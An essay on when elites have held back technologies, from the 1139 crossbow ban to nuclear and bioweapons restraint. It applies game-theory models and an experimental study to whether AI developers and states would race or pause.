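In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a gathering of the Catholic Church's leaders, forbade the use of crossbowmen and archers against Christians and threatened offenders with excommunication. The council called their art deadly and hateful to God but did not explain further. A common interpretation is that nobles disliked a weapon that let an ordinary soldier with little training kill an armoured knight. The ban had almost no effect. Richard I of England relied on crossbowmen and died of a crossbow wound in 1199, and later kings hired companies of crossbowmen from Genoa. The church had no army that could enforce the ban across Europe, and a king who obeyed it would have been at a disadvantage against one who didn't. Crossbows went out of use in war only when guns replaced them.

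European opponents of printing could use more force. Paris's guild of scribes kept presses out of the city for 20 years, according to Coşgel and colleagues, but by 1480 more than 110 presses were running across western Europe. They argue that European kings had less reason to object than the Ottoman sultans, because the kings no longer depended so heavily on the church for their right to rule. Universities had also taken the book trade away from the monasteries. Once Protestants began to spread their ideas in pamphlets, the church and some kings acted against printers, but mostly by banning particular books. In January 1535, after Protestants put up placards attacking the Mass, Francis I of France banned all printing on pain of hanging. He suspended the order within weeks and turned to a system of approved printers.

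France could not have stopped the books anyway. Robert Estienne, formerly the king's own printer, moved from Paris to Geneva in 1550 and kept publishing there. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Mokyr considers this kind of escape one of the main reasons for Europe's later technological lead. Europe's rulers rarely agreed on whom to suppress, so a heretic in one state could find a patron in the next, and a ruler who drove out talented people risked strengthening his rivals. Mokyr does not think political division was enough by itself. Scholars also corresponded across borders and shared Latin, so a writer in a small state could reach readers across the continent.

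Inventors could also move. According to a well-known story, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his knitting machine in 1589 because it would reduce hand knitters to begging. Lee took the machine to France. After his death, his brother brought most of the machines back to England, and they became the basis of an industry around Nottingham.

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey takes Elizabeth's attitude as typical of rulers before the eighteenth century. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), he argues that these rulers gained little from machines that replaced workers and had good reason to fear unemployed crowds, so they often sided with the guilds. As merchants grew more influential and Britain's power came to depend on trade, its government came to fear foreign competitors more than rioters at home. When crowds smashed spinning machines in Lancashire in 1779, the county's magistrates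 resolved that destroying machines there would only drive the machines to other counties, and that a national ban would drive them abroad.

When the Luddites broke machines between 1811 and 1816, the government had already decided to side with the machines' owners. The Luddites were mostly skilled textile workers who feared for their wages and their trade. Some were Nottinghamshire knitters who themselves worked on later versions of Lee's machine and objected to employers using it to make shoddy goods. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, more than the future Duke of Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men. The landowners who controlled Parliament did not resist industry, as Mokyr noted in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), and the workers who did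 resist it had no vote.

Machine-breaking did work in one part of the British economy, agriculture. In 1830, farm labourers in southern and eastern England destroyed hundreds of threshing machines that had been taking their winter work. The courts punished them harshly too, but in *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale, and that the labourers' movement was the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. Farm labour was so cheap that many farmers saved little by using the machines, and foreign competition did not threaten to ruin those who went without them.

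### When did a ban last?

| Technology | Roughly how long opponents held it back | Did one authority control the territory? | Could rivals exploit the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam railways in Austria | A few years, then slow growth until 1848 | Yes | Yes, in war and trade |
| Railways and factories in Russia | 20 years | Yes | Yes, as the Crimean War showed |
| Arabic-script printing in the Ottoman Empire | Over 230 years after the first press in Istanbul | Yes | Only slowly and indirectly |
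| Gunmaking in Japan | 200 years | Yes | Not until foreign fleets came |
| Crossbows in Europe | Hardly at all | No | Yes, in the next battle |
| Printing in western Europe | 20 years in Paris | No | Yes, by taking in the printers |
| Textile machines in Britain | A few years in some districts | Yes, and it backed the owners | Yes, by selling cheaper cloth |

The longest delays occurred where one government controlled the territory and a rival could not quickly exploit its backwardness. Foreign enemies alone were not enough to end a delay. The Ottomans had many throughout the period and eagerly copied their guns, but the lack of printed books had no obvious effect on the outcome of battles. With only seven cases, it is easy to find a pattern after the fact.

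The failures in Britain are weak evidence of what elites can do, because the people who wanted to stop the machines were not the elite. Parliament could have banned the power loom but did not want to, partly because it thought the industry would move abroad. The church of 1139 was an elite body, but it had little authority over soldiers. Governments that seriously tried to hold back a technology in their own territory usually succeeded for a while, though Francis I of France gave up quickly.

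Russia's restrictions on railways ended after defeat in war convinced a new tsar that he needed a railway network. Competition therefore overcame the restrictions mainly by changing what Russia's rulers wanted, rather than by getting around their control. This supports a weaker form of the competition claim, in which rivalry works by changing elites' minds and may take a generation to do so.

### Inventions that disappeared

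All of these technologies eventually spread, but historians mostly know about inventions that survived, so these cases don't show that blocking always fails. Suppose rulers tried to stop 100 inventions and 40 of them disappeared without a record. A historian who studied the other 60 would find that every attempt had failed, although 40 of the 100 had succeeded.

A few stories hint that rulers may have suppressed some technologies so thoroughly that no record survives. In *Capital*, Karl Marx repeats an Italian abbot's account of a late sixteenth-century machine in Danzig that wove several ribbons at once. The mayor feared that it would put weavers out of work, so he suppressed it and had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. The story may not be true. Similar looms appeared in the Netherlands soon afterwards and caused riots there. An emperor banned them throughout Germany in 1685,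 and Saxony did not openly allow them until 1765. If the Danzig killing did happen, people remember it partly because of these later looms, and without them the inventor might have left no trace.

We can't know how many inventions disappeared this way. A ruler could destroy a device that existed in one workshop and depended on one person's skill. It was much harder to eliminate something that many people understood and wanted, because another inventor or country would probably produce it again. The surviving cases may therefore be a fair guide to major technologies like railways, but a poor guide to inventions that a ruler caught early.

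A ban's eventual end is also a poor reason to call it a failure, because many people lived under it. About nine generations of Ottoman subjects passed between the first press in Istanbul and Müteferrika's licence. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* presents evidence that Ottoman rule had long-run effects on education in central and eastern Europe, and identifies the late spread of printing as a key reason. Rapid adoption of new technology harmed some people too. According to Frey, many British workers saw little improvement in their wages during the first decades of industrialisation, and a Nottinghamshire knitter who lost his living in 1811 did not benefit from what his grandchildren would earn.

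Rulers who wanted to stay in power only had to delay a threatening technology for their own lifetimes. Francis I of Austria died in power thirteen years before the revolution of 1848, and Nicholas I of Russia died in power fifty years before the revolution of 1905. A leader who cares mainly about keeping power for life may think a temporary ban very worthwhile, even if he expects his successors to abandon it.

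## How can competition drive a technology that its developers would rather slow?

Nicholas I could keep railways scarce in Russia, but he could not stop Britain from building one to supply the army besieging his own. The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed a general theory of this kind of competitive pressure in his doctoral work and restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. Dafoe directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the competitors in the AI race.

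Dafoe wanted to explain long-run patterns that nobody seems to have chosen. Germany and Japan, for example, returned to their pre-war paths of economic growth within about a decade of the Second World War. Farming spread across the world although it probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. Dafoe argued that outcomes like these would be hard to explain if history were just the sum of what people tried to achieve.

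### Kinds of technological determinism

People use the term "technological determinism" for several different claims. One, which Winner examined, is that designers can build their political aims into objects, as the planners of Paris did with straight boulevards that let cavalry reach a riot quickly. Another, technological momentum, is that a system tends to persist once people have invested money and skill in it. For example, a city that has spread out to suit cars is difficult to rebuild for pedestrians. Some writers stress unintended consequences, and think that societies move from one invention to the next without directing the process at all.

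Dafoe's own theory, which is about competition between groups, best explains how a technology could spread against the wishes of the people in charge. Momentum explains this less well because it starts only after somebody has built the system.

Dafoe also tried to reconcile his view with that of the social constructivists, the historians who showed that people's tastes and arguments shaped the bicycle. Scholars who study one invention closely tend to find human choices, while those who study centuries tend to find trends, and Dafoe thinks both can be right. He compares the trends to tides. Someone who knew only that wind and thrown stones make waves might laugh at the idea that the Moon moves the sea, until somebody discovered how it does so. Dafoe proposes competition as the mechanism behind the trends.

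### How competition selects

Dafoe's mechanism is competitive selection. Most groups are free to ignore a new technology until one of them uses it to become richer or stronger and can then undersell the others, conquer them or threaten to. Historians of technology often say that technology only opens a door and forces nobody through it, to which Dafoe answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

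This process is faster when the technology gives a larger advantage. Suppose two countries start out equally rich, and one adopts a technology that lets it grow by 3% a year while the other grows by 1%. After ten years the adopter has 55% of their combined income, which the other country could probably tolerate. After a hundred years it has 88%. If the adopter instead grew by 20% a year and the other country by 2%, the adopter would reach 88% in twelve years. These rates are only illustrations, but they show why a ruler who could ignore a spinning machine for a lifetime might not be able to ignore powerful AI for one term of office.

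Governments can respond to competition before they lose a war. Leaders imagine losing and act to prevent it, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. It makes competition much faster but also harder to observe, because the pressure works through leaders' beliefs about their rivals, and those beliefs can be wrong.

Milner and Solstad make a similar argument about states in *Technological Change and the International System*. They say that the structure of the international system affects how much states compete, and that leaders facing more competition are more willing to speed up the adoption of technology because they fear attack or coercion.

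### When is the pressure strong?

Dafoe's main case is Japan, which the sea protected for more than two centuries. Records of village guns show that he exaggerates when he says the Tokugawa shoguns paid gunsmiths to stop working until the country forgot how to make firearms. But his argument depends only on Japan having fallen far behind, and it had. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to use if they wanted him to stop firing, and told them he would return the next year with more ships.

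The case suggests that competition is strong when rivals can reach a country and the technology gives them a large advantage, though it also needs time to have an effect. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion hardly affects its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined, but said that claims that a country is falling behind an adversary still strongly influence its domestic politics. High costs can also push a country to change, as a military threat can. Dafoe said that Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its preference for local government, until they became too expensive and it built a national grid.

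In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts leave out human agency. Following the historian Alex Roland, he argues that people choose twice, once when they invent a technology and again when they adopt it. This is true, and Japan's rulers did debate what to do after Perry left, but by then refusing his demands risked bombardment. Competition still leaves people a choice, but it makes one option much worse, so it most strongly influences people who want to stay in power.

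### Simultaneous invention

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take the argument much further than Dafoe in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for their start-up, Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever it chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the bottom.

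The essay's main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain that April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom the essay quotes, thought it was normal in science for several people to make a discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

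Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had developed separately for over 10,000 years, both had irrigation, currency, monumental buildings and tax officials. They see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe similarly said in his interview that the ideas behind neural networks are old but had little effect until computing became cheap. He argued that once it was cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment with, someone was very likely to make the breakthrough.

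This is good evidence that few inventors are indispensable. If Bell had given up, the world would have had Gray's telephone instead. Stopping alone therefore delays a technology by roughly the developer's lead over the next one, which was about a month for the jet engine. The lead is also short in AI, where the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only months.

But simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone stopped. Nobody was trying to prevent Hall and Héroult from making aluminium. When two people independently invent the same thing, it shows that the invention was easy to find, but not that they would have succeeded if both their governments had banned the work. There is also no list of inventions that were possible for centuries but never made.

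In *Technocalvinism*, Drago offers a few candidates for that list. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that they could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto their backs instead of having them pull carts. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. These examples refute the claim that inventions always promptly follow their prerequisites. They are weaker evidence about AI, because far more people and money are devoted to finding the next step in AI than in any ancient craft.

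Drago also calls the essay's position unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always say that a technology people held back offered no decisive advantage. That is only partly fair, because Barnett and colleagues do specify that efforts to stop a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute. They say that countries could restrict nuclear power because they still had coal and gas. They admit that human cloning looks like an exception, but argue that it would take decades or longer to give anyone an edge. Testing their claim would require measuring a technology's advantage before knowing whether people had managed to restrain it, and Barnett and colleagues do not do this.

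### When, how and under whom

Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, even if they cannot forgo it forever. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, one of their examples of failure, did not stop the machines from spreading, but smugglers needed time to get the designs out. American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years, which is short in the history of cryptography but would be a very long time in AI. Either delay might be long enough to satisfy an ageing ruler.

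People can also influence which version of a technology wins. Drago gives the example of wind and solar power, which governments subsidised for years until they could match fossil fuels on cost. Dafoe considers such steering important but is more cautious about it. Someone who wants to change the order of inventions has to find two workable paths and predict where each one leads. Engineers could in principle have developed the seat belt before the car, but it is rarely so obvious in advance which safety device people will need.

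It also matters who gets a technology first. Von Ohain's jet engine was the first to power an aircraft, in 1939, and it flew for Nazi Germany. The jet engine was coming anyway, but it still mattered which air force had it. Likewise, even if powerful AI were certain to arrive, it could be controlled by one government, three companies or anyone with a computer. Elites who couldn't prevent it could still decide everything else about it, including who controls it.

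Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks this shows that Mechanize doesn't believe full automation is inevitable, since it would not need to recruit if it did. Mechanize could consistently reply that full automation is certain but its date is not, and that sooner is better. But this would mean that people's choices affect the date, and if engineers can bring it forward by joining, they can presumably delay it by staying away. Kulveit, another critic, adds that humanity could become better coordinated than it is now, in which case its past failures to steer technology would be a poor guide to the future.

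### A race between two developers

An example shows how competition can push two developers, A and B, into something neither wants. Each can race or hold back. A sole leader gains 10, and if they tie, each gains 5. Each developer that races also subtracts an expected disaster loss, d, from both results, because an accident would harm even a careful developer. The first number in each cell below is A's result and the second is B's.

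| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −d, 10 − d |
| **A races** | 10 − d, −d | 5 − 2d, 5 − 2d |

Suppose d is 2. If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and −2 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both then race and get 1 each, although they could have had 5 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

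Now suppose d is 6. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 5 by holding back. If B races, A gets −7 by racing and −6 by holding back. Each does better by holding back whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty or even much trust in the other to do so.

In this game, racing changes a developer's own result by 5 − d, whatever the other does, so each developer races if it believes d is below 5. If d is really 6 but both believe it is 2, they race and get −7 each, while expecting 1. One developer with a low estimate of d is enough to prevent mutual restraint. If A believes that d is 2 and B believes that it is 6, A races and B does not.

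An outside authority could also change the developers' choice without changing their beliefs. With d at 2, racing is worth 3 more than holding back, so a reliable fine of more than 3 would stop both developers from racing. Narrowing the gap between winner and loser would also work. If a sole leader got 6 and the loser 4, rather than 10 and nothing, each developer would gain only 1 − d by racing, so neither would race at a d of 2. But the example assumes that the only benefit of racing is a better chance of winning. If getting AI sooner also cured diseases or brought in revenue along the way, both developers would have more reason to race.

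### What would make two states pause?

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, the founding mathematical model of an AI race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes its main results. Competitors in the model choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the pressure to do so is greatest when they are nearly level. The race is safer when winning brings a smaller advantage, and probably more dangerous when there are more competitors. Less intuitively, knowing too much about a rival's progress also raises the risk of disaster.

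In the 2016 model, the harm from a disaster could not exceed the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues drop this restriction and ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Two of the co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

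Roussel and colleagues model two states, each of which either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. C is the harm a catastrophe does to each state. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, and does so safely, so "pausing" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent ban.

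Two states of equal ability each have a 50% chance of winning if they follow the same policy. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is 0.1, the racer's chance rises to 82%.

In a contest where the winner gets everything (W = 1), each state expects 0.5 if both pause. A state that breaks the pause expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 1.6. So if both states are pausing, they will continue to pause if they think a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. But if the rival is already racing, pausing makes sense only when C is above about 8.9.

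In general, a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

and to pause even though the rival races when

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Here s is the chance that a racer's victory is safe (0.85), B is (1 − s)/σ, and q is the state's chance of losing if both follow the same policy. For two equal states, the formulas give these thresholds:

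| Assumptions | Mutual pause is stable if C is above | States pause whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. Between the thresholds, either outcome is stable because each state does what it expects the other to do, so which one occurs depends on trust. Diplomacy could do the most good in this middle zone, which the two-developer game above did not have.

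Unequal states can choose different policies. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both followed the same policy, σ is 0.1, the winner takes all and C is 3. The leader then pauses, because it will probably win anyway and wants to avoid risking a catastrophe. The trailing state races, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It pauses too only if C is above about 3.6.

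These thresholds look low, because most people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as winning a race is good. But they depend on the model using the same number, 1 − s, for both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it, so that a state that takes little risk also gains little speed. Many people who favour racing believe it brings a lot of speed for very little danger. If a racer kept the 82% chance of winning but ran only a 1% risk of catastrophe, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 38.

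Roussel and colleagues argue that states' estimates of C are rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. These show growing concern, as do the calls for a slowdown that company leaders made in 2026. But a government can found a safety institute at little expense while it races, so we can't infer from one whether a president thinks losing control of AI would be twice as bad as victory is good, or twenty times as bad.

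### How people behave in an experimental race

The players in these models calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online and included 338 in their main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other company, and in every round both chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice.

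A Safe choice moved the company one step forward and an Unsafe choice one and a half steps. An Unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a Safe choice. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

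Always choosing Unsafe was quite reasonable in the low-risk group, where the maximum risk was 10%, but disastrous in the high-risk group, where it was 90%. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 each in the low-risk group but only about 7 in the high-risk group.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They did not. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. The prediction that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices failed too. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. (A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regressions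 and the discussion agree on this one.)

When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people reacted to their rival. For participants who had just played Safe and were in an average position in the race, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival played Unsafe. However, the type of regression the researchers had planned from the start allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

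The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just played Unsafe themselves, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those who were ahead more likely to play Unsafe again. The experiment therefore doesn't show that participants who are behind are more dangerous.

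Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition caused the risky play. Some people might have gambled just as much alone. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the fear about AI is that one developer's recklessness would harm everyone. The payoffs were artificial too. The game can show how strangers behave when a prize is worth 100 points and a setback costs them their earnings. It cannot show what a government thinks it would lose by coming second, or whether an executive with a board, a safety team and a regulator would make the same choices as an anonymous volunteer.

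### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the assumed payoffs of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Advocates of racing believe that whoever controls AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They also believe that a rival is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that these beliefs imply and revise it in two steps, using numbers meant only to rank the outcomes.

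| Result for one state | Racing advocates' view | After counting more dangers | After doubting domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They first argue that a race is more dangerous than its advocates think. Even if technical research makes AI do what its developers intend, as advocates often hope, the AI could still help a dictator or frighten a rival into a preventive war. Racing also leaves less time for that research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability. Many safety tests are also of little use if nobody can stop development when a system fails one.

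The second step concerns what the winner would gain. Domination may require a large lead, which may be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies could not yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. A country that feared being dominated might also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres before the rival could use its lead.

The first step alone does not change anyone's decision, because racing still earns 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if it races. The second removes the gain from racing alone, but racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. Their conclusion therefore depends on a further claim, that a state's choice affects its rival's. A state can reasonably aim for 3 each if holding back makes its rival more likely to do the same, but both end up with 1 if racing convinces the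 rival that it has to race too. The experiment modestly supports this claim, as participants tended to respond to Unsafe play by playing Unsafe themselves.

In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between rival laboratories and countries. They warned that talk of a race could start one. They took no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race whatever happened, but they considered such certainty unrealistic. Many defenders of the competition claim disagree, because they think the rival is almost certain to race.

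They consider two ways of influencing a rival, deterrence and cooperation. Under deterrence, each state threatens to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. They think this could delay progress but not halt it for good, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make the large, vulnerable data centres unnecessary. It could also lead to a missile strike on the wrong building. They prefer cooperation, with inspections to reveal cheating and penalties to discourage it, much like the fine in the two-developer game. They admit that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to outweigh the temptation to dominate the world, but point out that rival powers cooperated substantially during the Cold War.

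## Which powerful technologies have been held back since 1945, and why?

The Cold War superpowers eventually cooperated over nuclear weapons, but only after each had built thousands of them. Technological restraint is a deliberate decision not to develop or use a technology that is feasible and attractive to someone. It can apply to only part of a technology. Governments limited how countries test nuclear weapons and how many countries have them, but nobody stopped the weapons from becoming more powerful.

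### From the first atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb

In June 1945, two months before Hiroshima, seven scientists on the American bomb project warned the Secretary of War that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years. Their paper, *The Franck Report* (1945), said that foreign scientists already knew the basic physics and that the Soviet Union would surely find uranium somewhere in its vast territory. It said other countries might overcome the American lead in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

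To avoid an arms race, the scientists proposed showing the bomb to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island, then offering to give it up if other countries accepted effective controls. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for a bomb, though this would also rule out nuclear power. A looser scheme would let countries mine freely but track every pound mined. The government instead dropped the first bombs on two Japanese cities.

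International control still became official American policy within a year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how advisers led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the laboratory that built the bomb, drew up the most detailed plan. Under this plan, a United Nations authority would own every uranium mine and run every plant that could serve a weapons programme. It would spread the plants among several countries so that no country would be far behind if the scheme collapsed.

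The financier Bernard Baruch made the plan tougher before he presented it to the United Nations. His version required the Soviet Union to open its resources to a survey before the United States gave up anything important, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet counterproposal required all atomic bombs, which only the United States had, to be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect. It kept the veto and left each country to punish its own violators.

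The American and Soviet plans for controlling atomic energy each required the other side to take the first big risk. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have made the talks fail, and that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

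After the Soviet test, the American government had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which was expected to be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, unanimously advised the Atomic Energy Commission against an all-out effort. Six members wanted an unconditional promise not to build it. They feared it might become "a weapon of genocide", and thought the existing atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if the Soviet Union built one. Two others, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise, and expected that outsiders could detect a test by anyone who broke it. The committee did not oppose all nuclear weapons, since it also urged more work on battlefield atomic bombs.

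The historian Coffey writes in *Building the hydrogen bomb* that the commission voted three to two against the weapon. But the heads of the armed forces wanted it, and the defence secretary took their recommendation straight to President Truman. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the question for seven minutes and asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?" Coffey thinks Truman needed to look tough after the Soviet test, the communist victory in China and the discovery that a physicist on the wartime project had spied for Moscow.

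In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman promised that work on the bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. A memo in U.S. State Department records said it would be "disastrous" if the Soviet Union got such weapons first. Even Oppenheimer dropped his opposition after 1951, when a new design made the bomb look feasible. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, he did so largely because he thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build one. The United States tested its bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955.

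Coffey argues that the objections would have made no difference even if they had convinced Truman, because the Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb and its success would have set off a crash programme in the United States. He may well be right, but the claim was never tested, because Truman never offered the joint pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested. The American elite was also divided. Most of the responsible officials and all of their scientific advisers wanted to hold back, but the generals did not. Fear of a rival helped decide whom the president listened to.

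### Limits on testing and spread

Radioactive fallout gave ordinary people a reason to object to nuclear tests, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground. A 1996 treaty would ban all tests. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but it had not taken effect because several countries whose ratification it requires had not ratified it. The largest nuclear powers have kept to a voluntary moratorium since the 1990s, but it has become less secure, with the United States and Russia both threatening in late 2025 to resume testing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

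Governments did better at limiting the number of nuclear states. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 of them in the 1970s (quoted in Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks the world's arsenals, counts nine, with about 12,187 warheads between them. But the difference between 25 and nine is a bad measure of what policy achieved, because Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, and Yusuf (2016) found that forecasts of the nuclear future had generally been poor.

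The programmes that states began and then gave up are better evidence. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Sweden and Switzerland stopped early because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil gave up theirs once the Cold War ended, according to a former American air force secretary quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop, and allies such as West Germany and Japan had less reason to build nuclear weapons because it had promised to defend them.

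Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, while the five that already had them kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. The superpowers could not agree to disarm themselves, but they shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons and had considerable power to do so. They shaped the spread of the technology rather than blocking it entirely, and this protected their own position.

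### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, after more than 25 years of development. Germs were a cheap way to kill people over a large area, but officials who reviewed the programme for him found them slow and unpredictable as weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also lobbied hard against them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, so it had little to gain from perfecting a weapon that much poorer countries could then copy.

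The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but created no inspectorate. Compliance would have been hard to check anyway, because a vaccine factory can use much the same equipment to grow anthrax. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, signed it, and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. A defector revealed the scale of the programme to Western governments in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

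The American renunciation survived this enormous violation, which is partly encouraging. But the United States could tolerate being cheated over anthrax because it had nuclear weapons. A country would find it harder to accept the same risk with a technology its defence depended on.

### Cloning and heritable gene editing

When Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, human cloning became plausible. President Clinton barred federal funding for it within two weeks, and many countries later made it a crime. Cloning could give some infertile people children, and editing the genes of embryos could remove inherited diseases and perhaps one day make people healthier or cleverer. Scientists objected that both were unsafe, and Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Religious groups and much of the public objected in principle.

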